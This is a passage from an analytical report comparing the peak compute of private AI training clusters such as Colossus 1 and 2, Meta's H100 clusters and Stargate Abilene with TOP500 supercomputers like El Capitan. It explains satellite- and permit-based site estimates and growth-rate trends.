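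Russinovich said at a conference in May 2024 that Eagle's 14,400 GPUs had been "just a fraction of the ultimate scale of that supercomputer", according to Data Center Dynamics. The complete system would have needed only about 900 more H100s to pass Frontier at 16 bits. It would have needed around 29,500 in total, roughly twice Eagle's count, to pass Aurora. At the same conference, Scott spoke of a new system for OpenAI that Microsoft had "just deployed". A Microsoft cluster therefore probably passed Frontier between November 2023 and May 2024, and it may well have passed Aurora too, but the date cannot be narrowed further without a chip count.

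### Meta's two clusters in March 2024

On 12 March 2024 Meta (2024) described two clusters of 24,576 H100s each. This is some of the best evidence from any company in this period, because Meta gave the exact number and type of chip and explained how it had connected them. One cluster used a form of Ethernet and the other InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. Meta was already training its Llama 3 language model on at least the Ethernet cluster.

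Each cluster had a 16-bit peak of 24.3 exaflop/s, 61% above Frontier's. No plausible correction to Frontier's node count would close that gap. By this measure, private clusters had passed the TOP500 leader by March 2024.

Frontier ranked first for 64-bit arithmetic, though, and was not the fastest listed machine at 16 bits. Aurora, then No. 2, has a realistic 16-bit peak of at least 29.2 exaflop/s, and one of Meta's clusters reaches 83% of that. Meta presented its two clusters as separate systems on different networks, so adding them together would be wrong. Their combined 48.6 exaflop/s would be more than Aurora can realistically reach, but less than its nominal 53.5.

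Aurora was not fully working in March 2024. According to Lockwood, it scored 585.3 petaflop/s on its first appearance in November 2023. It reached 1,012 petaflop/s in June 2024, using 87% of the system. If each node ran at about the same speed both times, the first run used roughly half of the machine. That half had a 16-bit peak of about 15 exaflop/s, well below that of one Meta cluster. Counting only chips shown to be working together would therefore put Meta ahead of Aurora as well, at least until June.

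Meta's lead did not extend to 64-bit arithmetic, which HPL measures. Eagle's HPL score works out to 39 teraflop/s per H100. At that rate, one of Meta's clusters would have scored about 0.96 exaflop/s, less than Frontier's first result of 1.10.

### How xAI built Colossus 1

Colossus 1 was several times larger than the clusters before it, which removed most of the ambiguity in comparing private clusters with the listed leaders. In June 2024 Patel and Nishball wrote that xAI, Meta, and OpenAI with Microsoft were racing to build clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, and that each cluster needed over $4 billion of servers. They said no existing data centre building could power a cluster that large, and that xAI was converting an old factory in Memphis, Tennessee, because it had no other options.

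xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* gives the company's version of what followed. Outsiders told xAI to expect construction to take 24 months, but it finished the first phase in 122 days. It then doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in 92 days. The project ran from May 2024 to February 2025, with 276 days between groundbreaking and full scale.

The two phases add up to 214 days, which leaves 62 of the 276 unexplained. Perhaps xAI started counting the second phase some time after finishing the first. Epoch AI estimates that the site reached 100,000 H100-equivalents on 2 September 2024 and 200,000 on 17 February 2025, 168 days later. By either set of dates, the cluster took at least five months to double in size, not three. The total of nine months is still very short for a project of this size.

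Other sources broadly support the first count. Lockwood describes a cluster with over 100,000 H100s, eight to a server, connected by Ethernet. Supermicro and Dell each supplied half of the racks. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 4 September 2024) states that the leading training clusters had reached 100,000 GPUs that year. None of these sources is an audit, and some of their information may come from xAI or its suppliers.

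xAI gives the later count as both 200,000 and 180,000 GPUs, and describes all of them as H100s. Pilz and colleagues think the full cluster probably contained 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. This mix wouldn't change the calculated peak performance, because the H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed. Using 180,000 chips instead of 200,000 would lower the 16-bit total from 198 to 178 exaflop/s.

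Some of xAI's other specifications do not match the hardware. The company gives the total memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chips can read and write their memory, as 170 petabytes per second. Nvidia rates a single H100 at 3.35 terabytes per second, so that total would correspond to only about 51,000 chips. xAI also gives each server's network bandwidth as 2.8 terabits per second, but the nine 400-gigabit links that Lockwood lists add up to 3.6. xAI may have measured something else or mixed figures from different dates, so these discrepancies do not show that the chip count is wrong, but they make the published specifications a poor basis for checking it.

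xAI also called Colossus "the most powerful AI training system yet" when it was first built. Epoch AI's estimates are consistent with this, though by a small margin. They put Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, at 80,000 H100-equivalents on 11 August 2024, when Colossus 1 had only 25,000. If the conversion holds at 16 bits, Papillion had a peak of about 79 exaflop/s and had already passed Aurora. Epoch AI's record of the largest sites begins on that date, so Google's chips may have been there for some time. The figure is an estimate for a whole site, however, and does not establish that Google ran all the chips as one training cluster. Colossus 1 is the first crossing of every listed machine for which an owner gave a number, and it may not have been the first to happen.

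Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the cluster's owner and Anthropic as its user. Other sites have surpassed it in size since June 2025.

### El Capitan against Colossus 1

El Capitan entered the TOP500 at No. 1 in November 2024, about two months after Colossus 1 reached 100,000 chips. The calculation at 16 bits is:

- Colossus 1, first phase: 100,000 × 989.4 teraflop/s = 98.9 exaflop/s
- Colossus 1, full size: 200,000 × 989.4 teraflop/s = 197.9 exaflop/s, or about 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s
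- El Capitan: about 44 exaflop/s, or 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

El Capitan therefore had 44% of the private cluster's peak 16-bit performance when it took first place, and 22% three months later. xAI's lower count of 180,000 GPUs would make the second figure 25%.

On paper, 100,000 H100s outperform El Capitan even at 64 bits, the precision for which El Capitan's owners bought it. Lockwood gives the H100 a 64-bit peak of 33.5 teraflop/s for its ordinary units and 66.9 for its matrix units, which makes 3.35 or 6.69 exaflop/s for 100,000 chips. El Capitan's listed peak is 2.82 exaflop/s.

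The first phase of Colossus 1 was about 19% faster than El Capitan, whether the comparison uses ordinary units or matrix units for both. Dividing 6.69 by 2.82 gives a misleading factor of 2.4, because the first figure is for matrix units and the second, El Capitan's listed peak, is for the ordinary units of its MI300A chips. AMD rates the matrix units of those chips at twice that speed. The full Colossus 1 cluster was 2.4 times as fast as El Capitan on either basis.

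A theoretical lead of 19% would not guarantee a higher HPL score. Eagle's HPL result is a better guide because Eagle used the same chip. At Eagle's 39 teraflop/s per GPU, 100,000 H100s would score 3.9 exaflop/s, more than twice El Capitan's first result of 1.74 and well above LineShine's 2.20.

This extrapolation assumes that HPL would run as efficiently on Colossus 1 as on Eagle, but it would probably run less efficiently on seven times as many GPUs connected by Ethernet instead of InfiniBand. Even so, Colossus 1 needed only 17.4 teraflop/s per GPU, 45% of Eagle's rate, to beat El Capitan's first score. xAI would have had a good chance of taking first place in November 2024 if it had tuned and submitted a run. This argument does not apply to the newest AI clusters, because many of their chips are much slower at 64-bit arithmetic.

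### How much error the counts can absorb

Company statements often give no usable number. In 2024, Scott likened the Microsoft supercomputer that trained GPT-3 to a shark, GPT-4's to an orca and the next one to a whale. Even a stated number can be wrong by a large factor. Russinovich said that ordinary Azure clusters contain 1,000 to 2,000 servers, which would mean 10,000 to 20,000 GPUs. Lockwood thinks he meant 1,000 to 2,000 GPUs, because the larger networks are expensive and useful only for training.

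A company's total chip count is also easy to mistake for the size of a single cluster. Russinovich said that Microsoft had expanded its AI infrastructure by 30 times Eagle's size in six months. That would be about 432,000 H100s, but he was describing all of Microsoft's data centres. Meta's March 2024 announcement included a plan for 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, as part of a total stock equivalent to nearly 600,000, but the clusters it described had 24,576 each.

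Comparing clusters at different precisions can exaggerate the gap between them even when the chip counts are right. Patel and Nishball calculate that 100,000 H100s have 31.5 times the peak speed of the A100 cluster that trained GPT-4. They compare the H100's 8-bit speed with the A100's 16-bit speed because the A100 has no 8-bit floating-point format. At 16 bits for both, the ratio is 15.8.

It is harder to say when a group of chips counts as one cluster. According to Patel and Nishball, a "100,000-GPU cluster" usually means a campus rather than a single building. Connecting all the chips at full speed would cost too much at this scale, so engineers divide the site into "islands" with slower links between them. In one Meta design for up to 32,000 GPUs, the network between islands was seven times slower than the one inside them. Training software can work around this by keeping the heaviest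 communication within an island. Such a site still meets the definition of a private AI cluster, but its total peak performance overstates what it could achieve on a problem that needs fast links between all the chips.

Some chips will also be idle or broken. Operators keep spare servers switched on to replace failed ones quickly. Failures are frequent because there are so many parts. If each network link fails once in five years on average, as Patel and Nishball assume, a cluster with 100,000 links would have its first failure after about 26 minutes. A training run therefore always uses somewhat fewer chips than are installed, and it may use far fewer in the first weeks of a new site.

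These problems matter only if they are large enough to reverse the comparison. The table shows how many H100s it would take to match each government machine, first by 16-bit peak and then by its best HPL score, assuming each H100 contributes as much as in Eagle's run.

| Machine | H100s needed to match 16-bit peak | H100s needed to match best HPL score (64-bit) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 15,300 | 34,700 |
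| Aurora | 29,500 (54,100 at its nominal peak) | 26,000 |
| El Capitan | 44,500 | 46,400 |

Eagle is within 6% of the 16-bit threshold for Frontier, so a small error in either machine's chip count could change the result. Meta's 24,576 chips comfortably pass that threshold but fall short of Aurora's. More than 45% of Colossus 1's announced 100,000 chips could have been missing or switched off in September 2024, and the rest would still have exceeded every machine in the table at 16 bits, even with Aurora at its nominal peak.

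## Satellite images and permits: the largest sites since 2024

Few of the large AI sites built since Colossus 1 have a published chip count. But a data centre that can draw hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide, because it needs cooling machinery, backup generators and a grid connection, and most of this equipment stands outdoors. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company documents to estimate the computing capacity of such sites, and publishes the estimates in an open database, AI Data Centers. Its largest entry at the end of November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 33 times El Capitan's peak 16-bit speed.

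### Estimating a site from outside

Epoch AI's researchers usually first hear of a site from a company announcement, a news report or another database, according to its *Methodology*. If they know only the county, they look for freshly cleared land on free, low-resolution satellite images and then buy sharper ones. In Madison County, Mississippi, they identified Amazon's buildings by comparing them with a known Amazon site in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has rows of cooling units with fans, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation. Images from different dates show when builders cleared the land, finished the roofs and installed the cooling.

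Permits add details that images lack. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a company usually needs an air quality permit that states how many it will install and how powerful they are. Owners often install enough generators to power the whole site, but the largest AI sites increasingly have backup capacity far below their peak load. Gas turbines also need permits, and the applications can include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Some grid operators and utilities publish the large requests they receive for new power.

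The next step is to convert cooling equipment into megawatts. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling capacity limits how much computing a building can run. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the site's power:

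- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power, and peak PUE uses the maximum of each. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better information.

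Epoch AI checked its cooling model against a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, for which the model predicts 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit gives the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity in only one other case, and the model was nearly exact in both. Where Epoch AI had some other reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's results were 77% to 118% of that value. Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so it may be less accurate on new sites.

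Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external fans, so the model does not cover them.

The last step is to convert megawatts into chips. If the owner has not disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI infers it from estimates of which chips each company owned at the time, assuming that a chip enters service about three months after its sale. Epoch AI then divides the site's IT power by the power needed per chip, including a share of the server and network, to get the number of chips. It multiplies that number by the chip's peak 8-bit speed and divides by an H100's 1.979 petaflop/s to get the total in H100-equivalents.

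### One site worked through: Stargate Abilene

At Stargate Abilene in Texas, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI has six estimates of the site's facility power, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147. Their default ratios and Nvidia's specifications for its Blackwell rack systems give the following result for one building:

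- IT power: 147 MW ÷ 1.4 = 105 MW
- Power per chip: 1.2 kW × 1.74 for the rest of the server and network = 2.09 kW
- Number of chips: 105 MW ÷ 2.09 kW ≈ 50,300
- Computing capacity: 50,300 × 5 petaflop/s ÷ 1.979 petaflop/s ≈ 127,000 H100-equivalents

Eight buildings of this size would have 840 megawatts of IT power and 1.02 million H100-equivalents. The database's figures for the whole site at the end of November 2026 were almost the same, at 824 megawatts and 1.019 million.

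Depending on which of the six power estimates is used, eight buildings would hold between 0.96 and 1.31 million H100-equivalents. The full uncertainty is larger, because the assumed chip type and share of the building in use could also be wrong. Epoch AI expects its compute figure to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time for sites that have held the size record, and within a factor of 1.5 for others. Abilene has not held the record, so its range would be roughly 0.68 to 1.53 million. The estimate is probably more accurate than this range suggests, because the site's developer, Crusoe, has published figures for its power and number of GPUs.

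Outsiders can check this arithmetic more easily than the reading of the images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's public method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images in its model, which it sells to companies and does not publish.

### The record since August 2024

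The table lists the largest known site at each date. Colossus 1 went from groundbreaking to 200,000 chips in nine months, and later sites have kept a similar pace.

| Date | Largest known site | Chip owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | Papillion, Nebraska | Google | 80,000 |
| Sept 2024 | Colossus 1, Tennessee | xAI, now SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| Feb 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI, now SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
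| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 300,000 |
| Oct 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| Dec 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 470,000 |
| Feb 2026 | Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 490,000 |
| Mar 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 |
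| Nov 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |

In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the records up to that point and found that the largest site's capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since the launch of Colossus 1, doubling every seven months. The rate is uncertain because there are so few data points. When the researchers repeated the fit 1,000 times with random errors added to the sizes and dates, 90% of the results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, equivalent to doubling every ten months and every five months respectively.

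Colossus 2's later growth supports the central estimate. Extending the June trend to the end of November gives about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly the site's estimated size. Compute has grown faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. The single-site record for power doubles about every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The record for private clusters rose 18-fold in 27 months, from Papillion to Colossus 2. The top score on the TOP500 took eight years to rise by the same factor, from Summit to LineShine. The private figures are estimates of 8-bit capacity, while the TOP500 scores are measured 64-bit speeds, and falling interest in 64-bit hardware accounts for part of the difference in growth.

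The order of the record holders is less certain than the trend. The estimates show Prometheus passing New Carlisle in February 2026 by only about 4%, much less than the likely error in either figure, so New Carlisle may have stayed ahead. Epoch AI also thinks it has probably missed at least one record holder, perhaps outside the United States, where it has done less research.

### Operating and planned capacity

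Colossus 2 is better documented than most sites because SpaceX, SpaceXAI's parent company, described it in its S-1, the filing a company makes before first selling shares to the public. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the S-1 lists one cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, using 210 megawatts, and a second of 110,000 GB300s, using 220 megawatts. Nvidia also uses "GB200" for a module with two GPUs, but here it must mean one GPU, because 210 megawatts is 1.9 kilowatts per processor, about what a single GPU and its share of a server need.

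The images broadly match the filing. In September 2025 the site had 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts. By April 2026 SpaceXAI had added a large array of dry coolers and begun others. The two clusters total 556,000 H100-equivalents.

The evidence for the next stage is less direct. The S-1 described at least 220,000 further GB300s as a coming expansion, and Epoch AI concluded from the cooling equipment and gas turbines that they were running by mid-June 2026. Epoch AI calculated that those chips would bring the site's IT power to 946 megawatts, but the cooling could support only about 850 megawatts and the turbines about 900. The conclusion is still reasonable, though the whole expansion may not have been running at full power. By the end of November, the site's estimated IT power had risen to 1,246 megawatts. That increase was about half the growth Epoch AI had projected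 for early 2027.

The next table compares the five largest sites at the end of November with the last projection for 2026 that Epoch AI made for each in June.

| Site | June projection (H100-equivalents) | End of November estimate (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 by July | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,000,000 by November | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 by late June | 818,000 |
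| Prometheus | 1,000,000 by October | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 740,000 by mid-June | 769,000 |

Four of the five reached or roughly matched their projected size, but Prometheus was almost a quarter below it. The largest miss, a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, run by the data centre company QTS, is not in the table. In June, Epoch AI expected it to reach 990,000 H100-equivalents by mid-November. It was not among the five largest sites at the end of November, so either construction was late or Epoch AI had revised its estimate. Projections only a few months ahead can therefore be badly wrong, even for sites already under construction.

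The figures for later years are less certain. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projected 2.0 million H100-equivalents for Google's Goodnight site in October 2027, 3.5 million for Cedar Rapids in November 2027 and 3.7 million for Meta's Hyperion at the start of 2028. None of the three was close to its projected size in late 2026.

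SpaceX's own plans are larger still. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reported in September that 660,000 more GPUs would bring SpaceXAI's total to nearly 1.44 million, and that the company was building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to run them. That total implies that about 780,000 GPUs were already in place across the company. According to Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis, in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, SpaceX was aiming in November for about 13 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2027. They think the target is possible and have identified more than 9 gigawatts of it, but only 3.6 gigawatts were under construction.

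Grid connections are also easy to overstate. On 29 November Elon Musk posted that Colossus 2 was getting a 500-kilovolt connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federally owned electricity supplier, for almost 1 gigawatt of additional power. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), TVA had not confirmed the amount, the date or the line. TVA's last documented approval was for more than 100 megawatts.

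### Colossus 2 against the listed machines

H100-equivalents in the database measure 8-bit speed. The conversion also works at 16 bits for Colossus 2, because the H100 and the Blackwell chips installed there all run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8 bits. At 989.4 teraflop/s per H100, the site's 1,475,000 H100-equivalents have a combined 16-bit peak of about 1,459 exaflop/s.

El Capitan is a stronger rival than LineShine at low precision. IT-Online reports that El Capitan scored 16.7 exaflop/s and LineShine 7.92 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, a version of the TOP500 benchmark that allows lower-precision arithmetic on the way to a 64-bit answer. No reliable figure is available for LineShine's peak 16-bit performance.

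Pilz and colleagues' work implies 44 exaflop/s for El Capitan, which can be checked using the machine's core count. TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) lists 11,340,000 cores. Each MI300A chip has 24 processor cores and 228 GPU compute units, so the machine has 45,000 chips. AMD rates each chip at 981 teraflop/s for 16-bit work, for a total of 44.1 exaflop/s.

Colossus 2 therefore has about 33 times El Capitan's peak 16-bit speed. If the site's estimated size is off by a factor of 1.3, the ratio could be anywhere from 25 to 43. The ratio would be 27 against Aurora's nominal 53.5 exaflop/s. In February 2025 Colossus 1 had 4.5 times El Capitan's 16-bit peak, so the gap has widened about sevenfold in 21 months.

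The difference is far smaller at 64 bits. The 110,000 GB200s in the S-1 have a combined 64-bit peak of about 4.4 exaflop/s. The 330,000 GB300s add only about 0.4 because they are so slow at 64 bits. The total of 4.8 exaflop/s is 1.8 times the theoretical peak of 2.736 that TOP500 lists for LineShine. If SpaceXAI submitted Colossus 2, most of its chips would add almost nothing to its TOP500 score.

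### Huawei's site at Horinger

Satellite images can also reveal some of China's computing, much of which does not appear on the TOP500. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined the Inner Mongolia campus of Huawei, the country's largest designer of AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They excluded the northern zone because it has few cooling towers, and AI servers tend to need more than ten times as much power as ordinary servers in the same space, and therefore more cooling. That left four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

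Several signs suggested that three of the four buildings were operating by August 2026. One satellite image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans have coloured ghosts around them, which appear when an object moves between a satellite's exposures in different colours. There were also parked cars and no construction work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the IT power of those three buildings at 170 megawatts, after allowing for a report that only about 76% of the racks in the area were occupied.

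Cottier and Bye calculated from Huawei's estimated chip sales that the three buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, and the total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The range is wide because they inferred the power, occupancy and type of chip.

The study put Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, using the earlier figure of 1,112,000 for Colossus 2. With the end-of-November estimate, Horinger has 5.5%, and even the top of its range would be less than 10%. But Horinger is large by the standards of the TOP500. If the conversion holds at 16 bits, its central estimate is about 80 exaflop/s, 1.8 times El Capitan's peak, although the bottom of its range would be slightly below that peak.

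Horinger has 5.5% of Colossus 2's computing capacity but uses about 14% as much IT power, so China's disadvantage at this site comes partly from less efficient chips, not only from smaller buildings. Another building would bring Horinger to a projected 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, less than a tenth of Colossus 2's present capacity.

Horinger may not be China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents for another campus in Inner Mongolia. In June the database also listed 130,000 for Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, but Cottier and Bye did not include it among the sites likely to match Horinger, so that estimate has probably been lowered. Errors this large make the ranking of Chinese sites very uncertain, but no known Chinese site is close to the largest American ones.

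### How much of the world the database covers

When the database opened in November 2025, it covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15% of global AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of capacity. On 3 December Epoch AI put the share at 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The global total used to calculate these shares is also an estimate, based on chip sales.

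More than half of the world's AI chips may therefore be at sites missing from the database. Many are probably in data centres below 100 megawatts, which are harder to find and get less news coverage. These omissions matter little for the size record, because the researchers look for the largest sites first. If they have missed a site larger than Colossus 2, the private lead over the TOP500 is more than 33-fold.

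### Chips, users and networks

Satellite images do not show which chips a building holds, and the choice of chip greatly affects its computing capacity. New Carlisle has more IT power than Stargate Abilene (1,037 megawatts against 824) but a fifth less estimated computing capacity, because Amazon's own Trainium chips do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt. The chips in a building can also change. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Most of that increase would come from newer chips rather than additional power.

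The user of a site is often uncertain too. Google owns the chips at Omaha, but the database lists Google DeepMind only as a "speculative" user. At the VNET campus, even the owner of the chips is uncertain, though it may be ByteDance. The owner and user can also be different companies. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of that site's computing capacity, which SpaceXAI still owns. Such deals don't show up in satellite images, and many are secret.

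The cooling equipment also does not show whether the chips are training a model or answering users' requests, since both turn electricity into heat. The listed users of Colossus 2 are SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes AI programming tools. With three companies sharing the site, a single training run is unlikely to occupy all of it for long.

For a comparison with the TOP500, the most important unknown is whether a network joins a site's buildings into one cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre whether or not they are networked, so its largest data centre may not be the largest training cluster. New Carlisle overtook Colossus 1 in Epoch AI's database in June 2025. Three months later, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) still described Colossus 1 as the largest single coherent cluster in full operation, leaving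 aside Google's linked sites.

El Capitan ran its benchmark as one machine, and there is no public evidence that Colossus 2 has ever done the equivalent. The S-1 describes Colossus 2's first 220,000 GPUs as two separate clusters, the largest parts of the site that the owner has explicitly called single clusters. Each would have a 16-bit peak of about 275 exaflop/s, a little over six times El Capitan's, compared with about 33 times for the whole site at present.

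## A dataset of 500 AI supercomputers: growth rates and ownership

Data on a few very large machines are enough to show when private clusters overtook the supercomputers on the TOP500 list, but estimating growth rates and ownership shares requires data on many more. Pilz and colleagues collected records of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. By their estimates, the leading systems became 2.5 times as fast each year, and companies' share of total performance rose from about 40% to 80%. Later data support both trends, although the study missed most of the world's AI chips and contains some errors that affect comparisons with the TOP500.

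### Building the dataset

The study's definition of an AI supercomputer automatically counted Nvidia's data centre GPUs and Google's TPUs as chips suited to training large models. For less familiar chips, the researchers looked for low-precision formats such as FP16, dedicated matrix units, fast memory and previous use in training a notable model.

The researchers set the minimum size at 1% of the leading system's performance, comparing machines by their highest speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits. This threshold was below 1,000 H100-equivalents until August 2024 but had reached 2,000 by March 2025 because the leading system, Colossus 1, had grown to 200,000 chips.

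The researchers counted chips by campus because counting by building would have split clusters that span several buildings. They wanted to test whether each site's network could support large training runs, but owners rarely publish enough detail. They therefore included some sites with unknown or inadequate networks, reasoning that an owner can upgrade a network for roughly 10–20% of the system's cost.

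The researchers automated most of the collection. They ran Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" in consecutive 12-day windows, which returned more than 20,000 websites. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted the names and chip counts of any clusters on those pages, and removing duplicates left about 2,500 candidates. The researchers checked these by hand, and Epoch AI staff rechecked more than 500 key entries. Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for systems in China. Other entries came from company announcements, a database of notable AI models, and the TOP500 lists from June 2014 to November 2024.

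The full collection had 825 entries. The researchers removed 99 entries, most of which were below the threshold, along with 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might not be single clusters, 15 with weak evidence and 113 that were still only planned. Of the remaining 470, 389 had begun operating since the start of 2019. The researchers used all 470 to calculate ownership shares. They based the main growth rates on the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest at 16-bit precision when they began operating, so those rates describe new systems near the top.

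### Growth from 2019 to 2025

The table gives the factor by which each measure grew per year, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets. Performance is the theoretical 16-bit peak, and costs are in 2025 dollars.

| Measure | Leading systems, all owners | Leading company systems |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2.54 (2.35–2.74) | 2.69 (2.47–2.92) |
| Number of chips | 1.60 (1.45–1.78) | 1.82 (1.66–2.00) |
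| Performance per chip | 1.60 (1.49–1.71) | 1.50 (1.44–1.57) |
| Hardware cost | 1.92 (1.76–2.11) | 2.06 (1.88–2.26) |
| Performance per dollar | 1.36 (1.29–1.42) | 1.33 (1.28–1.39) |
| Electrical power | 1.95 (1.77–2.15) | 2.16 (1.98–2.35) |

The performance of AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling about every nine months. Using more chips and using faster chips contributed equally to this growth overall, but companies relied more on adding chips.

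Leading government and university systems grew more slowly than company systems, by a factor of 1.9 a year (1.6–2.2). If the two sectors had grown at the same rate, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.022).

Costs are much less certain than performance. Where an owner had not reported the cost, the researchers multiplied the price of the chips by 1.64 to cover the rest of the servers, by 1.23 for the network between them and by 0.85 for a bulk discount. They excluded the building and electricity, and they expect the result to be within a factor of three of the true cost 90% of the time. They estimate that Colossus 1's hardware cost $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip, compared with about $200 million for Summit's.

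The choice of starting date probably raises the growth rate. Pilz and colleagues found several machines from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend, including Summit, but left them out of the regression because they had searched those years less thoroughly. Summit was still the fastest AI supercomputer in June 2019. From then until March 2025, the record rose 57-fold, from Summit's 3.46 exaflop/s to Colossus 1's 198, an average of only 2.0 times a year. The figure for Summit comes from the paper's table of leading systems, which confirms that the footnote giving ten times as much is wrong.

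Growth since the study ended has been faster than projected. By extending its trends, the study projected that the leading system would reach 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s in June 2026 and 10^21 in June 2027. Colossus 2 reached about 1.1 × 10^21 by June 2026, a year ahead of the projection. For June 2030, the study projected a leading system with 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s and two million chips, with hardware costing $200 billion. It identified electricity as the most likely obstacle.

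### How quickly the gap with the TOP500 opens

Pilz and colleagues took the TOP500's growth rate from *Green HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2024), which found that Rmax doubled every 1.87 years on average, equivalent to growing by a factor of 2^(1/1.87), or 1.45, each year. A second footnote error gives this as 2.35 times a year, although the same footnote also contains the correct calculation. At 2.35, the performance of listed machines would have grown almost as fast as that of AI supercomputers.

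The correct figure of 1.45 describes the TOP500 list's recent growth well, but not its whole history. The No. 1 machine on the first list, in June 1993, ran at 59.7 gigaflop/s, and Frontier reached 1.194 exaflop/s thirty years later, which is growth of 1.75 times a year. Benhari and colleagues do not specify whether their average refers to the No. 1 machine or the whole list, but they identify a slowdown in 2013. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (a follow-up by Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025) reports that growth since then has matched a doubling every two years, or 1.41 times a year. The leading score rose 18-fold from Summit to LineShine, or 1.44 times a year, so 1.45 is a reasonable rate to compare with the AI trend.

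If two groups of machines each grow by a constant factor every year, the ratio between them is multiplied each year by one factor divided by the other.

| Faster group | Slower group | Yearly growth of the gap | Time for the gap to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI systems, 2.5 | TOP500 leader, 1.45 | 1.72 | 4.2 years |
| Leading company AI systems, 2.7 | TOP500 leader, 1.45 | 1.86 | 3.7 years |
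| Leading company AI systems, 2.7 | Leading public AI systems, 1.9 | 1.42 | 6.6 years |

The last row is the most even comparison, because both rates are for 16-bit peaks, but it is also very uncertain. A tenfold gap would take 18 years using the closest ends of the two confidence intervals, and less than four using the furthest ends.

Individual machines show a similar trend up to early 2025. Microsoft's 2020 cluster for OpenAI had 0.36 times the 16-bit peak of the TOP500 leader, and in February 2025 Colossus 1 had 4.5 times the leader's peak. The ratio grew about 1.7-fold a year, but companies spent most of that period catching up, and government machines still led the dataset in June 2023.

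The gap has since widened much faster than it would have at any of these rates. At 1.86 times a year, it would have tripled between February 2025 and November 2026. Instead it grew about sevenfold, to 33 times El Capitan's peak, because Colossus 2 was ahead of the trend and El Capitan was still the most powerful government machine.

### Chip design and investment

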